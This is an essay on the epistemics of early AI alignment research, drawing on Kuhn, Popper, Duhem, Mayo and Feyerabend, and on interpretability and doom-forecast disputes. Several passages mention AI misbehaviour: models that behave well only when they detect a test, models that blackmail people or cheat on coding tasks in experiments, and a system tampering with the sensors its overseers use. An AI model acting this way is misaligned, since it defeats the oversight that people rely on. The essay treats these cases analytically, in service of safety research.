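# Protecting Early AI Alignment Ideas While Keeping Them Answerable to Evidence

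## The problem and the ideas needed to discuss it

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three uses of the term. In one, a system is aligned when it reliably does the tasks its users give it, so a language model that follows instructions without inventing facts is better aligned than one that invents them. In another, a deployed system is misaligned if it creates or worsens harmful social trends, such as the spread of misinformation. The oldest use, from around 2016, concerns highly capable future systems that might pursue goals of their own and escape human control. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) points out that researchers cannot ethically "test to failure" with such systems, as engineers ordinarily do, because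 a failure could harm a whole civilisation. They therefore have to work from sparse and indirect evidence.

Many alignment research agendas (lines of work planned around a few guiding ideas) begin with an idea that seems important but that nobody can yet test. Suppose a researcher suspects that a neural network stores each concept it uses as a separate internal "feature", and that someone who could read the features would know whether the network was about to do something harmful. This matters a great deal if it is right, but the researcher may not be able to define a feature or name an observation that would show that a network has none. Colleagues then have to decide whether to fund the idea for five years or ask for a test now.

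### Kuhn on fields without a paradigm

The usual vocabulary for this situation comes from Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of his 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for a scientific achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that is impressive enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. "Normal science" is research that builds on such an achievement. Researchers who learned their field from the same models seldom disagree about fundamentals, and they share standards for good work.

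Before a field has a paradigm, it is divided into competing schools. Until the end of the seventeenth century, some writers thought light was particles given off by bodies, some thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others explained it partly by something the eye sends out. Each school emphasised the phenomena its own theory explained best. Each author had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and wrote as much to answer the other schools as to explain nature. Fact-gathering in such a period is close to random, because nobody has a reason to prefer one observation to another. Almost none of the early accounts of electricity mention that chaff, once drawn to a rubbed glass rod, bounces off again. The effect looked mechanical, and researchers recognised it as electrical repulsion only later.

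Kuhn considered these people scientists, but he thought their combined work fell short of science. In electricity, the contest ended when Benjamin Franklin explained the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, better than anyone else could. His theory still did not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. On Kuhn's account, a paradigm has to seem better than its competitors, but it never explains every known fact.

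Normal science then consists of solving puzzles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains Kuhn's comparison with a crossword, whose solver expects that an answer exists and that finding it depends mainly on skill. Some puzzles resist solution, and Kuhn called the worrying ones anomalies. Researchers ignore an anomaly or explain it away if they can. The field enters a crisis only when especially troublesome anomalies accumulate. Its members then lose confidence in the paradigm and may replace it. On this account, even a mature science does not give up its guiding theory because of one contrary result.

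### The label "pre-paradigmatic" and an objection to it

Many alignment researchers say their field is still at the stage of competing schools. The group Dovetail works on agent foundations, which is alignment research that seeks mathematical theories of goals, reasoning and agency before relying on experiments. Its *Pre-paradigmatic* defines the title term to mean that the field has an agreed cluster of problems but no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. Dovetail accordingly describes much of its research as a search for definitions.

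Some evidence supports this description. The three uses of "alignment" that Jha and colleagues separate can conflict. A technique that makes a model invent fewer facts helps against misinformation, yet someone who fears a takeover may object to it because it makes the model more competent. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) describes a field deeply split between researchers who study how models behave and researchers who study what happens inside them, with limited communication between the two. The field also seems to have few shared standards of proof. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. The sample is small and one person coded all of it, but even the top of the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such checks, 27.8%, is low enough to suggest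 that independent checking is not common practice. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations openly.

The objection to the label "pre-paradigmatic" comes from LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, the rationalist and effective altruist discussion sites where the label is most popular. One alignment researcher who also reads widely elsewhere reported there that the claim "we are all pre-paradigmatic" hardly appears outside these circles, and suspected that it reflects the community more than the problem. According to this complaint, forum readers reward tentative first steps and pay little attention to posts that pick a framework and design something with it. Some funders have said they want to support pre-paradigmatic work, which gives the people they fund a reason to stay at that stage. And anyone who rejects every existing framework as fundamentally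 flawed has an excuse not to read other people's results.

Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, makes a narrower case about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internals. Sharkey argues that this subfield took nearly all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience, and that researchers who dislike a paradigm still have one. But Sharkey grants that someone who sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning could fairly call it pre-paradigmatic. Other forum members reply that "pre-paradigmatic" is shorthand for having no *satisfactory* paradigm for the most important parts of the problem.

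The disunity is real, and people outside the forums report it too. But the field's immaturity does not by itself mean that a particular agenda deserves patience. Kuhn's history gives little support to an agenda without results. The schools of electricity merged because Franklin solved a problem that members of other schools also recognised, and most of the next generation followed him, not because the schools explained their views to one another at length.

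### Falsifiability, and what a failed prediction refutes

Critics of a vague agenda often call it unfalsifiable. The word comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted a criterion to separate empirical science from everything else. A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation, even if nobody has made that observation or expects to. "Training a model on insecure code never makes it hostile on other subjects" is falsifiable, since a single hostile model would contradict it. Falsifiability comes in degrees, because some claims rule out much more than others. "Training sometimes has surprising effects" rules out almost nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* covers his usual contrast between Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicted a definite result that measurement could have contradicted, and psychoanalysis, which he thought could be made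 to fit any behaviour.

Popper held that one reproducible result against a theory is enough to reject it. The French physicist Pierre Duhem had identified a difficulty with this decades earlier. As Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued, a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone. To get from a general idea to a prediction, the physicist needs further assumptions, about the instruments among other things, which philosophers call auxiliary hypotheses. Write H for the idea, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary hypotheses and O for the predicted observation. The prediction has the form

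(H and A₁ and … and Aₙ) → O.

If O does not appear, the experimenter can conclude that at least one of H and A₁ to Aₙ is false, but not which.

Duhem gave an example from optics. Franz Neumann had assumed that the vibration in a ray of polarised light is parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, two beams meeting near a reflecting surface should produce alternate light and dark bands parallel to that surface. No such bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the brightness of the light. Henri Poincaré showed that a physicist can keep Neumann's hypothesis by using potential energy as the measure instead. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and inspect each wheel, but a doctor cannot dissect the patient and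 has to infer where the illness is from symptoms of the whole body.

*Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* (Joy, 1979) argues that Duhem never implied that scientists can always rescue a hypothesis by adjusting other assumptions. An adjustment must also fit all the other evidence, and there may be none that does. Duhem's argument leaves open how a scientist should decide, in a given case, what to blame for a failed prediction.

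### A failed interpretability experiment

The idea about features has the same difficulty. Researchers who look for features often use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that they train to re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large stock. They hope each feature will correspond to something a person can name.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of whether autoencoders help with the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used to build the detector. They reasoned roughly that if the autoencoder has found the features the model really uses, a detector built from a few of them should pick out what is essential and still work on unfamiliar prompts. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers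 trained directly on labelled examples of the model's activity.

The idea could be wrong, and networks may not store concepts as separate features at all. The tool could also have failed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial setting with known features, and sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Because the features were there by construction, this result is evidence against the autoencoders but not against the idea, though real networks may differ from the artificial setting. A third possibility is that this particular network had no single feature for "harmful intent", which is a human category, but had good features for other things.

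Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders, but did not rule out that autoencoders are useful on other tasks. Taken together, the evidence counts more against current autoencoders than against the belief that networks contain features. Smith and colleagues responded by giving fundamental work on autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment", which did not require them to decide whether features exist. Sharkey thought the subfield entered a crisis, in Kuhn's sense, when they published their result.

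### Two ways to go wrong

A field that judges ideas under these conditions can reject a good one or keep an empty one. The Leyden jar illustrates the first risk. According to Kuhn, the electricians who thought of electricity as a fluid could barely explain the well-known attractions and repulsions. A strict referee would have had good grounds to reject their work. Yet several of them tried to bottle electricity because they believed it was a fluid, and at least two investigators independently invented the jar in the 1740s. Kuhn doubted that someone experimenting at random would ever have found it.

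Pursuing an empty idea wastes money and years of capable people's work. In alignment, the harm could be greater if developers come to rely on a method that gives no real assurance about their systems. The error can also last, because no result can contradict an idea that rules nothing out, so its supporters are never forced to abandon it.

Stricter standards generally make a field more likely to drop good ideas, and looser standards make it more likely to keep empty ones. Keeping an empty idea is the easier mistake to see, because an agenda funded for ten years leaves a record that people can criticise. Nobody can point to the discoveries that an abandoned idea would have led to, so any estimate of how often a field drops good ideas is partly guesswork.

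### Three things people mean by "unfalsifiable"

Much of the argument over early ideas goes astray because one word covers three different conditions, which call for different responses.

An idea may not yet be precise enough to test. For example, Sharkey lists the lack of a satisfactory definition of "feature" among interpretability's unsolved anomalies, and suspects that it causes many of the subfield's other conceptual problems. More experiments will not necessarily help, since nobody can say what a given result would mean. The remedy is to refine the concept until it yields a claim that could be wrong, and a critic can reasonably ask whether the definitions are becoming more precise each year.

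An idea may instead be precise but untestable with current methods. Newton's theory that light consists of projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. François Arago proposed a way to compare the two speeds, but, as Duhem recounts, the procedure was unworkable until Léon Foucault modified it and found that light is slower in water. The earlier lack of a workable test was not a defect in the prediction. Some claims about AI systems more capable than any that exist also can't be tested yet, and for the most dangerous systems the obstacle is ethical as well as technical. Someone who makes such a claim can still state in advance which observation would count against it, and can look for weaker tests on existing systems.

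The remaining condition concerns how people behave. The holders of an idea may make a definite prediction, see it fail, change an assumption, and do the same after each later failure. Popper condemned such patching as intellectually dishonest. Duhem's argument complicates that verdict, because any single change may be proper. Poincaré's defence of Neumann was sound physics, and blaming the autoencoder for a failed experiment may well be correct. A critic can therefore learn little from one change, and has to ask whether any change in the whole series led to a success that the holders had not already built in.

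An agenda can move between these conditions. It may begin as a vague hunch, become a precise claim that can't be tested until a suitable model exists, and end as a doctrine that its supporters adjust after every disappointing result.

Philosophers and researchers disagree about how to treat an idea before it has been tested. Popper's followers ask its holders to expose it to a serious test as early as they can. Others reply that early criticism, which must rely on immature concepts and instruments, kills good ideas along with bad ones. Imre Lakatos proposed judging a research programme by its record over time. Its members may protect a "hard core" of central claims while they revise a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, provided the revisions lead to successful new predictions. Larry Laudan distinguished pursuing an idea from accepting it, so a researcher can have good reason to work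 on an idea without believing it. Michael Polanyi stressed tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people cannot fully put into words. On this view, an experienced researcher's sense that an idea is promising deserves some weight before the idea is tested.

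## The case for demanding tests early

Popper (1959), in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, listed four ways a determined supporter can save any theory from any result. The supporter can add an assumption after the fact, change what a term means, dismiss the experimenter as unreliable, or blame the theorist for deriving the wrong prediction. Popper conceded that a theory's logical form can't show whether it is open to refutation, because this depends on how its holders treat it. He therefore proposed a rule of conduct that scientists should decide in advance not to save a theory by these means, and should test it afresh if they find that someone has.

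Under this rule, a new auxiliary hypothesis is acceptable only if it makes the whole system more testable, meaning that the theory rules out more than before. In the DeepMind experiment, for example, detectors built on sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes. A supporter of features might answer that the autoencoder was too small. Popper could accept this if the supporter added that an autoencoder ten times larger must beat the probe, because the theory would then rule out a result it had allowed before. He could not accept the answer that features exist in a form no present tool can detect. He also gave no weight to a promise that somebody will derive the right result later, but he let scientists attribute a single unrepeatable measurement to error.

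The rule is harder to apply than to state. Popper's example of a bad rescue was the contraction hypothesis of George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. The hypothesis explained their failure by supposing that moving bodies shrink in the direction of travel. Popper wrote that it had no falsifiable consequences. He admitted in a later footnote that this was a mistake, and claimed only that the hypothesis was less testable than Einstein's special relativity. Popper made this mistake about a famous case decades after the event, so a grant panel could also misjudge a new idea.

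### Severe tests

Popper's rule deals with failed predictions. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has worked out what a successful one is worth, given that a hypothesis may pass a test that it would have passed anyway. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets two conditions for data x to support a hypothesis H. The data must agree with H, and the test must have had a high probability of giving a worse result for H if H were false. Written as a probability,

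severity = Pr(a result that fits H less well than x does; H is false).

The part after the semicolon is a supposition, not an event with its own probability. Severity measures how thoroughly a test has probed a claim rather than how probable the claim is.

Mayo's worked example is the temperature of a body of water. Single readings have a standard deviation of 10 degrees Fahrenheit, so the average of 100 readings has a standard error of 10/√100 = 1 degree. The average comes out at 152, and the claim that the true mean, μ, is above 150 passes a severe test. If the claim were false, μ would be at most 150, and a high average would be most likely at exactly 150. Even then, Pr(average ≤ 152; μ = 150) is about 0.98. This probability is the claim's severity, and it falls to 0.84 for "μ is above 151" and 0.16 for "μ is above 153". Water at exactly 153 degrees would give an average above 152 in 84%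 of samples, so an average of 152 is very weak evidence that the water is hotter than 153.

Similar arithmetic applies to safety testing. Suppose a developer claims that a model misbehaves on fewer than 1% of requests, and sees no misbehaviour in 100 requests chosen at random. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63, so this is a fairly weak test. With 300 requests, the chance rises to 0.95. But the calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as it does elsewhere. If it can recognise tests and behaves well only in them, the chance of seeing a failure, and therefore the severity of the test, is close to zero however many requests the developer tries.

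Many Bayesian statisticians deny that severity matters once the data are in. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers measure evidence with the Bayes factor, Pr(x; H₁)/Pr(x; H₀), which compares how probable two hypotheses make the data. Mayo replies that the better of two hypotheses may still be poorly tested. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so by this measure it is overwhelming evidence for "90% of swans are white" over that hypothesis, even though every other percentage above zero remains possible.

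Severe tests suit limited claims better than grand theories. Newton's theory of gravitation passed many tests that it would also have passed if it were false and general relativity were true. Some philosophers conclude that severe tests of high-level theories are impossible. Mayo's answer is to test one aspect of a theory at a time, which can be slow. Physicists could use the eclipse observations that made Einstein famous to show that the sun bends starlight by more than the Newtonian amount, but they then had to refute a series of Newtonian explanations separately, many of which fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction did. Mayo says there was no stringent estimate of the effect until radio observations of quasars in the 1960s. Physicists could test even general relativity, Popper's favourite theory, long before they could test it conclusively, and a reasonable critic of a young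 agenda can ask only for an early test.

### Tests that cannot tell anyone anything

Some tests are useless because of how the data relate to each other. Kleiner and Hoel (2021) proved two theorems about this for theories of consciousness in *Falsification and consciousness*, and the same structure can arise in alignment.

An experimenter studies a physical system, such as a brain, and obtains a dataset o. One part of it, the prediction data oᵢ, describes the system's internal workings and might come from a brain scan. Another part, the inference data oᵣ, is usually the subject's report, from which the experimenter infers an experience, inf(o). The theory uses the prediction data to specify a set of possible experiences, pred(o). A falsification occurs at o if

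inf(o) ∉ pred(o),

that is, if the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones.

Kleiner and Hoel call the two kinds of data independent if, for any oᵢ, oᵢ′ and oᵣ, some change to the physical system replaces oᵢ with oᵢ′ and leaves oᵣ unchanged. In their proof, they also assume that the theory is minimally informative, meaning that for every dataset there is another for which the theory makes an entirely different prediction.

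1. Take any report and a system that produces it. From the system's internal data, the theory predicts a set of experiences A.
2. Because the theory is minimally informative, some other internal data would lead it to predict a set B that has no member in common with A. Because the data are independent, some system has those internals and produces the same report.
3. The experimenter infers the same experience from the same report. That experience cannot belong to both A and B, so there is a mismatch for at least one of the two systems.

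The argument works for every possible report, so if the data are independent, either every inference is wrong or the theory is already falsified. "Already" means that a system that contradicts the theory could exist, even if no one has examined it. Artificial neural networks provide easy examples, since an engineer can rebuild a network's hidden layers without changing its outputs.

The other theorem covers the opposite case, strict dependence between the two kinds of data. Here some function f gives oᵢ = f(oᵣ) for every conceivable dataset, so the report fixes everything the theory uses to make its prediction. A theory that implies strict dependence is either already falsified or empirically unfalsifiable, meaning no conceivable dataset would contradict it. The simplest example is behaviourism, which equates experience with behaviour, so oᵢ and oᵣ are the same data. Running an experiment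 on such a theory adds nothing, because anyone who knows what the experiment can record already knows whether the theory will pass.

The claim that a model "looks aligned" can go wrong in this second way. Suppose a developer theorizes that models with good scores on a set of behavioural tests have acceptable goals, then checks the theory by inferring each model's goals from the same scores. The data used to check the prediction then depend entirely on the data used to make it. A particular model can still fail the tests, so the claim that it passes is falsifiable. But this check could never detect a model that scores well and has bad goals, which is the case that worries people who fear an AI takeover.

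The developer could predict from the model's internals instead. If behaviour on the tests remained the only check, the first theorem would apply again, because two networks can give the same answers and differ inside. For consciousness, Kleiner and Hoel suggest looking for a "lenient dependency", in which the two kinds of data are related but neither strictly dependent nor independent, though they know of no current theory that has one. Alignment researchers are probably better placed. A physicist can test a theory of how temperature arises from molecular motion because a thermometer measures temperature separately. Consciousness researchers have no such instrument, since they usually assume that the physical system alone determines both kinds of data. A model's goals, if it has any, should affect what it does in some situations. Alignment researchers can therefore look for situations that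 were not used to make the prediction, including ones where the model has no sign that anyone is testing it.

### Kwa's argument from Kuhn

The alignment researcher Thomas Kwa reaches a similar conclusion from Kuhn's history. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had advised people in a pre-paradigmatic field to put a lot of effort into explaining their tools, strategy and frames, meaning their basic ways of seeing the problem. He considered this a necessary step towards a paradigm. Kwa thinks the advice is misguided. On his reading of Kuhn, an approach becomes a paradigm by solving problems that people with other approaches already considered important, not because researchers talk until they agree on some weighted average of their frames. Kwa thinks researchers should talk to one another mainly to learn which problems the others care about, and then attack those problems with their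 own methods. He named five people whose clusters of researchers might supply the problems, from Nate Soares, known for theoretical arguments that alignment is very hard, to David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks.

Kwa's reading fits the case of Franklin and the Leyden jar. It also gives a young agenda a target that its own members did not choose, which makes it harder for them to grade their own work. But he added that researchers first have to develop a frame far enough to solve something with it. He set no limit on how long that may take, so a patient funder and an impatient one could both accept his argument. The clusters in alignment also disagree about what "alignment" means, so there may be few problems that all of them consider important.

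### The dispute over "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

In November 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy, demanded tests from the field's best-known pessimists. Their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) attacked *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The book argues that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will have preferences alien to ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

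Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, rather than evidence from the superintelligence itself. If Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes no such predictions, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable." They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would make such capable models behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with these facts all along. Popper prohibited rescuing a theory in this way.

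The book contains a partial answer. Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence" because developers repeatedly trained them to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could equally suspect a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office of plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, LessWrong user S.K. replied to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett and colleagues. S.K. argued that current models probably know when someone is testing them, and that no known model could survive without humans or take over, so a model with bad goals would have no reason to try. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay objected to its standard of evidence, and held that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated people who accept only empirical evidence.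 In the same thread, Yudkowsky answered a side dispute about whether money influences his views by pointing out that he had sharply changed MIRI's mission twice, in 2001 and in the early 2020s. Both changes were towards greater alarm, so they do not show that reassuring evidence would move him.

By Mayo's standard, both sides have weak evidence. If S.K. is right, today's models would seem about as friendly whether or not the pessimists' theory is true, so their friendliness is not a severe test of the claim that they are safe. The pessimists' own evidence is weak for a similar reason. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of incident, such as models blackmailing people in experiments or cheating on coding tasks. They say that a theory of "alien drives" predicts these incidents and a theory that "it's easy to make AIs nice" does not. But as with the white swan, ruling out one rival theory does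 not rule out the others. Barnett and colleagues propose another, that models pick up human drives, and argue that it explains all six kinds of incident better. S.K. answers that some behaviour really is alien, such as GPT-4o's obsession with spirals.

Probability theory also limits what the pessimists can say. For any theory H and possible observation E,

P(H) = P(H | E) P(E) + P(H | not E) P(not E).

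The probability of a hypothesis, P(H), is a weighted average of its probability if we see the evidence E and its probability if we don't. So if seeing E would raise P(H), failing to see E must lower it, perhaps only slightly. If the six incidents support the theory, their absence would have counted against it. A participant in an earlier forum debate used this argument to show that MIRI's view must have been falsifiable all along, whatever its defenders said. The defenders replied that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a human without being able to predict its moves. Their critics answered that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also predict where it will appear before the impact.

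I think the critics have the stronger argument about confidence. Someone who is nearly certain of the endpoint is claiming to understand the process that leads there, so they should be able to name at least one observation along the way that a rival theory would not predict. An untested theory may still be true, and the essay gives no reason to think that a lack of tests makes it false.

### Does early testing favour what is easy to measure?

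The main objection to demanding tests early is that it will push researchers to study whatever is easy to measure. A defender can reply that such tests lack severity. A benchmark that a badly motivated model would pass as easily as a well-motivated one has a severity near zero, however precise the scores are. Kwa's advice also offers some protection, since other groups are unlikely to be impressed by a solution to a problem that nobody thought important.

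Warnings against easy work can also do damage. One newcomer to alignment research reported that the forums' advice to tackle the hardest part first, and to distrust safe and publishable projects, had led them to do either nothing or work that was only loosely connected to the problem. They changed their mind when they saw that working researchers build on earlier papers and rely on experiments. This is one person's experience, but a reader made a good suggestion in reply, which was to look for ways to test the hard part first.

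The objection still applies to ideas that are vague. Calculating a test's severity requires knowing how the test would probably turn out if the idea were false, and nobody can know that about a "feature" until someone defines the term. Kleiner and Hoel, whose theorems likewise apply only to theories that make predictions, grant that some current theories of consciousness may not be specific enough to make any. A funder who insists on a number while an idea is still vague will probably get one, but it may have little to do with the idea.

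## The case for sheltering new ideas from early criticism

A failed prediction shows only that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false. When an idea is new, many of the other assumptions are also new, or come from sciences that have not caught up with it. People who want to shelter new ideas conclude that an early failure is weak evidence against an idea, and that a field that drops ideas because of early failures will lose good ones along with bad ones.

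### Tenacity and proliferation

The best-known philosophical defence of this view is Paul Feyerabend's *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970), a reply to Kuhn. Under his "principle of tenacity", scientists should choose the theory that promises the most fruitful results and stick to it even if it runs into considerable difficulties. Hilary Putnam had proposed that scientists keep a theory until it becomes inconsistent with the data, but Feyerabend wanted them to keep it even then.

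One reason to shelter a new theory from early criticism is that it can improve, and may come to explain facts that once seemed to refute it. Another is that experiments can go wrong. When Dayton Miller repeated the Michelson–Morley experiment and got discrepant results, physicists took about 25 years to explain them. Feyerabend's main argument concerned the other sciences that a test relies on. To test Copernicus's claim that the Earth moves, an astronomer had to make assumptions about the atmosphere, how objects behave on a moving body, and whether a telescope shows what is really there. Nobody could expect all these subjects to improve just when Copernicus needed them, so his theory might conflict with observation only because they had not yet developed enough.

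Feyerabend held that if contrary facts can't remove a theory, a rival theory has to. Suppose scientists develop an alternative that makes the established theory's difficulties more conspicuous and promises a way to solve them. The alternative is now the more promising theory, so under the principle of tenacity itself, scientists should switch to it. Feyerabend's "principle of proliferation" is therefore that scientists should invent alternatives even when the accepted view seems to be in perfect order. Oliveira emphasises in *The Cosmological Divergent Proliferation in Feyerabend's Pluralism* that Feyerabend always coupled the two principles, so a scientist who keeps a theory through every difficulty and ignores its rivals is following only half of his advice.

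Feyerabend's purpose was closer to Popper's than it may seem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*, the point of having many theories was to maximise the chances of falsifying the existing ones. Tenacity still left ideas open to argument. Feyerabend objected to eliminating an idea early, but not to criticising it early, and he expected people to develop their ideas with the help of criticism, which included comparing them with the alternatives.

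### Evidence that only a rival makes visible

Feyerabend's main example was Brownian motion, the constant motion of small particles suspended in a fluid. The second law of classical thermodynamics rules out a machine that does work just by drawing heat from surroundings at a single temperature. A Brownian particle appears to do this, taking heat from the fluid and using it to push against the fluid's resistance. Scientists had observed the motion for decades without agreeing that it refuted the second law.

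Sirtes and Oberheim, in *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies*, explain why physicists could not settle the matter by closer observation. A direct refutation would have required following the particle's exact path, to calculate its changes in kinetic energy and the energy it spent against the fluid, and measuring the heat the fluid lost, to show that the two amounts matched. Neither measurement could be made precisely enough, partly because the instruments would have disturbed the system.

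In 1905 Albert Einstein got round the problem by using a rival theory, which treats heat as the motion of molecules. He used it to calculate the statistical behaviour of suspended particles, which an experimenter could check without measuring any heat transfer. He wrote that if the particles moved as predicted, classical thermodynamics could not hold precisely even for bodies large enough to see in a microscope. If they did not, he wrote, that would count heavily against the molecular theory. Jean Perrin confirmed the predictions between 1908 and 1911. Even Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent of atomism, then accepted that classical thermodynamics had only limited validity.

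Philosophers disagree about whether the rival was indispensable. Laymon (1977), in *Feyerabend, Brownian Motion, and the Hiddenness of Refuting Facts*, argued that scientists neither needed nor thought they needed an alternative theory to justify a description of Brownian motion that directly refutes thermodynamics. *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion* (1988) replies that nobody had refuted the second law before the molecular theory's predictions came true, and that nobody could have without a successful rival. Laymon did allow that a successful rival lends support to the experimental description that refutes thermodynamics. So a field can benefit from keeping rival theories alive even if it could, in principle, have managed without them.

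Google DeepMind's test is a modest example. The sparse autoencoders compared poorly with the linear probes, but the probes were a rival tool rather than a rival theory.

The Brownian case offers less support for sheltering an idea that is still vague. By 1905 the molecular theory of heat was decades old and thoroughly mathematical, and Einstein said in advance which result would count against it. Its history supports patience with an unpopular theory that can make predictions, but extending that patience to a hunch requires a further argument.

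### Productive mistakes and butterfly ideas

In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, written in 2022 for Conjecture, the alignment company where he worked, Adam Shimi said that he would not bet on any existing alignment proposal but thought the field was making progress. In his view, research seldom advances through one clearly correct insight. People build on unpromising ideas, correct them, and often discard all but a small part. Copernicus's system at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's, and computer science grew out of a dry debate about the foundations of mathematics. The phrase "productive mistakes" comes from the mathematician Goro Shimura's recollection of his friend Yutaka Taniyama, who made many mistakes, "mostly in the right direction."

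Shimi then went through seven alignment agendas, giving both his doubts about each one and what he thought it had contributed. One was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. He disagreed with the way the problem had been framed and with every proposed solution. But he counted the work as progress because it had pushed people to either solve the problem or explain why they couldn't. He also wanted variety among researchers, because each way of looking at a problem eventually yields less and less new evidence.

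Shimi conceded that most strange ideas will turn out to be garbage, but said that many brilliant ones had looked like garbage too. A commenter replied that a lot of garbage had also looked like garbage at first, and asked whether the successes had shared any quality people could have recognised at the time. Shimi's essay doesn't identify one. We remember his cases, like continental drift, which others cite, because they succeeded, so we cannot use them to estimate what share of unpromising ideas succeed. The same commenter pointed out that a failed attempt at one problem is often useful for another. That is good for science in general, but alignment researchers need a solution to their particular problem.

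A milder proposal is for speakers to label fragile ideas in conversation so that listeners hold back objections for a while. Some LessWrong members call an idea that is too fragile for argument a "butterfly idea". The name comes from the image of someone crushing a butterfly and then holding it up as proof that butterflies can't fly. The speaker gives the label before describing the idea, and the listener then helps explore it. Both understand that helping does not mean agreeing, and that agreeing would not commit anyone to act.

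The LessWrong member who proposed the rule illustrated it with a friend's suggestion that would have required costly action. The writer began to argue but stopped when the friend protested, and they talked at length about the friend's goals and evidence. A week later, all the original objections had proved sound, and they dropped the plan. The writer still thought the talk worthwhile because it revealed what the friend cared about, but added that it took a lot of time and made sense only with someone close. The writer almost never raises such ideas in public, where people don't read closely. A private talk between friends offers little guidance to someone allocating a research budget.

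### Wentworth's streetlight argument

John Wentworth thinks the field already abandons difficult ideas without anyone deciding that it should. In his 2024 LessWrong "postmortem", *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares most alignment researchers to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on ELK, learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she has made no headway, and moves into governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. He gets some toy results, so he continues. His funders keep funding him because they can see that he has produced something, though they can't easily tell whether it makes human survival more likely. If this happens often enough, most of the field will be working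 on easy problems, and Wentworth notes that this would happen whether or not those were the right problems.

Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. In his example, Carol, also working on ELK, notices that a system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders whether one could do without accurate sensors, but she sees no way to begin, turns back to something easier within seconds, and finds a justification afterwards. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical background of a postdoctoral physicist, who he says can often see where to start, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

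The selection argument is plausible, and it applies well beyond alignment. An agent foundations researcher has complained that theorists of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, long studied only unrealistically simple settings because theorems about them were easier to prove. But Wentworth assumes that most alignment researchers are looking in the wrong place, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. Under his model, someone making slow progress on a hard problem also looks the same as someone making none, because neither has anything to show. One commenter pointed out that this creates a difficulty for funders. Another thought Wentworth much too confident in dismissing ELK and debate, and suspected that people often stop at the first apparent hurdle. A third compared his view to that of the language and vision researchers who insisted that neural networks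 were only imitating intelligence.

The psychological argument can also support the opposite conclusion. Another LessWrong member has suggested that vast, vague aims such as reducing the risk of extinction can be comfortable because nobody working on them ever fails visibly. Fear may lead a researcher to avoid hard problems or to avoid measurable ones, and an outsider can't readily tell which.

Wentworth would give some researchers more patience than others. In the discussion under his essay, he proposed asking whether a piece of work will still be relevant once researchers have solved the rest of the problem. By that standard, he dismissed most work on aligning systems built with present methods, but granted that interpretability might be on track if the field had about ten times as much time as it seems to have.

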